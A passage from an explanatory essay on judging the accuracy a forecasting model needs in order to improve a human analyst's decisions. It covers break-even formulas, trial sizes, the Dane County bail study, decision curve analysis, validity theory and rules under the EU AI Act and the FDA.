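In the seventh study, of spinal X-rays, orthopaedic specialists improved from 78% to 86% even when the AI was wrong, so the formula gives no sensible break-even point for that study. The specialists may have corrected some mistakes just by looking at the X-ray again.

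Shared evidence raises the threshold when the analyst doesn't notice that it is shared. Amin and colleagues studied a person who knows how good she and the AI are but treats their evidence as independent. She therefore counts the shared part twice. If less than half of the AI's evidence is already known to her, she still benefits from any AI, however weak. Above half, a weak AI harms her. When she has no other knowledge of the likely outcome, the AI has to have processed at least

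n × (2λ − 1)

reports to avoid harm, where n is the number of reports she has read and λ is the share of the AI's reports that are among them.

In the earlier example, the analyst had read 20 reports and the weak model had processed five. By this formula, the model lowers her accuracy if she has read more than 62.5% of the reports it processed. If she has read all five, her accuracy falls from 69.1% to 68.2%. The loss is small, but an ideal analyst would have lost nothing, and a test on analysts who read different sources would not reveal it.

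A decision maker's trust in an algorithm also changes with experience. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three ways this could happen. She may follow the algorithm more as she sees its output more often, and less as it flags more cases than she can handle or as she notices more errors. Each of these would change Rc and Rw together.

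The superiors should therefore measure aided accuracy at several levels of model accuracy, such as 55%, 65% and 75%, and check whether the results fall on a straight line. They could create weaker versions of the model by reversing some of its correct predictions at random, but some of those errors would be on easy cases, which a real model would rarely get wrong. Training the same model on less data should give more realistic errors.

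### Testing analysts with and without the model

A useful test measures unaided, aided and model-alone performance on the same cases. The model-alone results require no extra people. If the aided analysts judge each case before they see the prediction, the unaided analysts should also get a second look at the evidence. Otherwise, an improvement that came from looking twice may seem to come from the model, as may have happened with the spinal X-rays.

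The organisers have to know which predictions were wrong and include enough of them to estimate Rw. Getting enough is easier with a weak model. Among 1,400 judgements, about 560 concern wrong predictions if the model is 60% accurate, but only about 42 do if it is 97% accurate. The organisers could add errors, but analysts who noticed them would trust the model less than they would at work.

Rare events also make estimates imprecise. At a base rate of 2%, 1,400 cases include just 28 events, and a measured hit rate of 70% would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points in either direction. Adding events would reduce this uncertainty, but people search differently when events are common. The organisers should therefore run the main test at the real base rate and report any test with extra events separately.

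The required number of judgements depends mostly on the size of the difference they want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements.

| Difference to detect | Judgements per group |
|---|---|
| 65% against 70% | 1,400 |
| Analyst alone against copying the weak model (69.1% and 59.9%) | 420 |
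| Analyst alone against ideal use of the equal model (69.1% and 74.2%) | 1,200 |
| Analyst alone against ideal use of the weak model (69.1% and 70.5%) | 17,000 |

A test of ordinary size can reveal serious over-reliance on a weak model, but it is unlikely to confirm that the model helps. An office that insists on proof of benefit will therefore reject almost every weak model, including those that would help a little. That may be a sensible policy, given how small the benefit is.

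Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, because some analysts are better than others. Suppose each analyst judges 50 cases, and differences between analysts account for 5% of the variation in whether a judgement is right. Each group then needs 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. To detect a difference between 65% and 70% accuracy, the organisers would need 97 analysts per group instead of 28. Having every analyst work both with and without the model would reduce this number, but working in one condition could affect an analyst's judgements in the other.

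Estimates of the break-even point are less precise than estimates of accuracy because errors in three measured quantities combine. In the running example, even 1,400 independent judgements per group would give a break-even point of 55% with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 67%. The superiors would do better to test the model they intend to buy than to rely on a threshold derived from another model.

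### When the decision changes the outcome

Scoring is harder if the analyst's warnings affect events. If she predicts unrest and the government sends mediators, a quiet month could mean she was wrong or the mediators succeeded. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) solved a similar problem for bail decisions. A judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or demands a cash deposit. If the judge demands cash, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble without it.

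Their solution is to show the algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. On average, the two halves then contain the same number of people who would behave well if released without a deposit. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases, and the judge correctly releases 600 such people without the recommendations and 620 with them. The recommendations must have spared 20 people an unnecessary deposit. Researchers can also count directly how many released people went on to offend, so they can tell how much the recommendations changed the error rate, even though they never learn the rate itself.

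The method assumes that the recommendation affects the person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. In the unrest example, officials who might act on the model's prediction could learn of it only through the analyst.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm scored each person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen them and 76% when the judge had, but seeing them did not detectably change the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on too many people. A large language model also did worse, though it dated from 2024 or earlier.

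With about 945 cases in each half, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more if a third of the decisions were wrong. The results show no sign that the recommendations helped, but they don't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Raji and Liu make a different criticism. The trial's only judge saw recommendations in every other case, and so may have paid less attention to them than if they had appeared every time. If so, a trial that randomises cases underestimates the effect of using the algorithm all the time. If the judge instead tires of frequent high-risk scores, the trial overestimates the effect. Raji and Liu suggest assigning some decision makers to always see the recommendations and others to never see them.

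In simulations of such designs with the Dane County data, the estimated effect on decisions grew as much as tenfold for one group of defendants and hardly changed for another. The changes in attention were an assumption of the simulations, so the results show how large the distortion could be, not that it happened. For the unrest office, randomising analysts instead of months would avoid the problem but require many more analysts.

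*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) made all three comparisons. It tested reviewers who checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, and reviewers using the AI generally did better than either alone. They caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice.

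The study reports how much of the gap between unassisted people and the AI is closed when they work together. This measure makes sense when the AI is better than its users, but it would mislead an office whose model is less accurate than its analysts, because the gap is then negative. The ideal analyst using the weak model would score −0.15 even though the model improved her accuracy.

### Other ways to judge adequacy

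The idea that adequacy depends on the decision is much older than these experiments. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, argued that any fixed standard will be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others. He drew on the value of information, which is how much a more accurate input would improve a decision. He also counted a model as successful only if people used it, so he made senior managers' confidence part of adequacy. A weak model that managers trust too much would pass that part of his test. McNamara, Trucano and colleagues (2008), in *R&D for Computational Cognitive and Social Models*, also tied the evaluation of social models to how people would use them, but put more emphasis on gathering evidence systematically and openly.

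Bair, Weisel and Brown (2010), in *A Risk-Based Validation Approach for Irregular Warfare Models*, came closest to the break-even calculation. They were evaluating a US Army simulation of how a civilian population responds to insurgents and government forces. They argued that a model's error creates risk only if it leads to a worse outcome than would have occurred without the model. By this standard, a wrong forecast is harmless if the analyst rejects it or would have made the same mistake without it.

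Bair and colleagues' method rates each risk by its probability and severity, following a US military safety standard. The model's user decides how severe a bad outcome would be, and testing provides the probability. Testing can stop when no further result could change the rating. This rule is practical when the superiors can't measure Rc and Rw, but Bair and colleagues say validation mainly addresses the danger of accepting wrong information. Analysts also make worse decisions when they reject correct forecasts, and testing the model alone would miss both problems.

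Some uses of a model need no minimum accuracy at all. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, defined a bad model as one that data contradict, or that nobody has been able to test. He thought most military combat models were bad in this sense, but listed six legitimate uses for such models:

- organising data
- running part of an automatic system that people judge by its results
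- arguing that a plan which fails under favourable assumptions would also fail in reality
- prompting new ideas
- illustrating an idea in order to sell it
- training people to behave in a certain way

The unrest model could serve the fourth purpose by suggesting districts the analyst had not thought about. Hodges insisted that a bad model can only be a source of ideas, and that the user must find out what is true by other means. He proposed judging such a model by the number of good ideas it produces for its cost, and compared it with paying his 15-year-old nephew to write numbers on blank charts. Analysts who found a plausible explanation for the nephew's numbers would be in the same logical position as if a combat model had produced them.

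A model that people use while making decisions has to meet a stricter test. Hodges would measure how much such an aid helps its user, and he noted that the gain could be negative if the aid slows her down or misdirects her. But people rarely use a model only for its assigned purpose, because even an analyst who receives a list of districts "for ideas only" sees which one is at the top.

Bigelow and Davis would attach the limits to the approval itself, with labels such as "valid for exploratory analysis". They also recommend running a model under many combinations of assumptions instead of relying on a best guess. The superiors could treat the break-even formula in the same way. If Rc could be anywhere from 80% to 90% and Rw from 40% to 55%, an analyst who is right 69% of the time alone would break even with a model accuracy between 40% and 73%. A model that is 80% accurate is acceptable under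 every combination, while the weak model's value depends on which combination is true.

Medical researchers often use decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It gives a model credit for each event it finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm:

net benefit = (events found − w × false alarms) / number of cases

The weight w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of finding an event. Researchers plot net benefit over a range of weights to compare acting on the model's flags with acting on every case and acting on none. In the region with 10,000 cases and 200 events, the better model's flags include 140 events and 2,940 false alarms. Acting on those flags is the best of the three policies if the benefit of finding an event is between 21 and 114 times the harm of a false alarm.

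This formula avoids the main defects of accuracy as a measure because it accounts for both the base rate and the costs. But researchers usually apply it to the model's output, which assumes that people will do whatever the model recommends. The superiors could instead apply it to the analyst's final decisions made with and without the model.

Validity theory, which comes from psychological testing, examines the claim that someone wants to base on a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt it to machine learning in four steps: state the claim, list the conditions that would make it true, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the claim to fit the evidence. The claim that a model will be right 70% of the time on new cases normally requires enough test cases, none of them used to build the model, and new cases that come from the same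 source as the old ones. For a model that predicts unrest, the last condition could easily stop holding after a change of government. The claim that the model will improve an analyst's decisions also depends on her evidence and her trust in the model, which no score for the model alone can establish.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, ask the prior question of whether the model predicts the right thing. A model that accurately predicts arrests may be poor at predicting crimes, because police do not arrest everyone who offends. If the unrest model's developers took their outcomes from newspapers, its measured accuracy may be for predicting news coverage rather than unrest. Any test that used the same newspapers to decide what had happened would then give wrong values for both a and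 Rw.

The choice of T also matters. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that the alternative to a predictive system is often a simple rule or checklist rather than unaided judgement. If the office could give its analysts a one-page checklist that raised their accuracy from 69% to 71%, the weak model would no longer be worth buying on its own. Liu and colleagues also describe a large trial in which employment caseworkers mostly ignored a statistical tool's recommendations. A model that its users ignore has no effect on decisions, whatever its accuracy, so raising the minimum in the contract would not help.

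### Required accuracy in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions, but it sets no general figure. A separate article requires that people be able to oversee such systems and be aware of their tendency to rely on them too much. Neither article requires the provider to measure the accuracy of decisions people make using the system.

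US regulation of medical imaging offers a precedent for basing the minimum on aided performance. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration issued a rule for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. It requires manufacturers to show that the software improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed. In the terms used here, the rule sets T just above unaided performance. It doesn't specify how large the improvement must be or how accurate the software must be on its own.

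An office buying an unrest model could write a similar requirement into its contract, but the seller might reasonably object that it controls only a, since the buyer's training, workload and choice of analysts largely determine Rc and Rw. The office and the seller could share the risk by testing the office's own analysts before the sale, using the results to agree on a minimum accuracy, and repeating the test whenever the model or the analysts' sources change.
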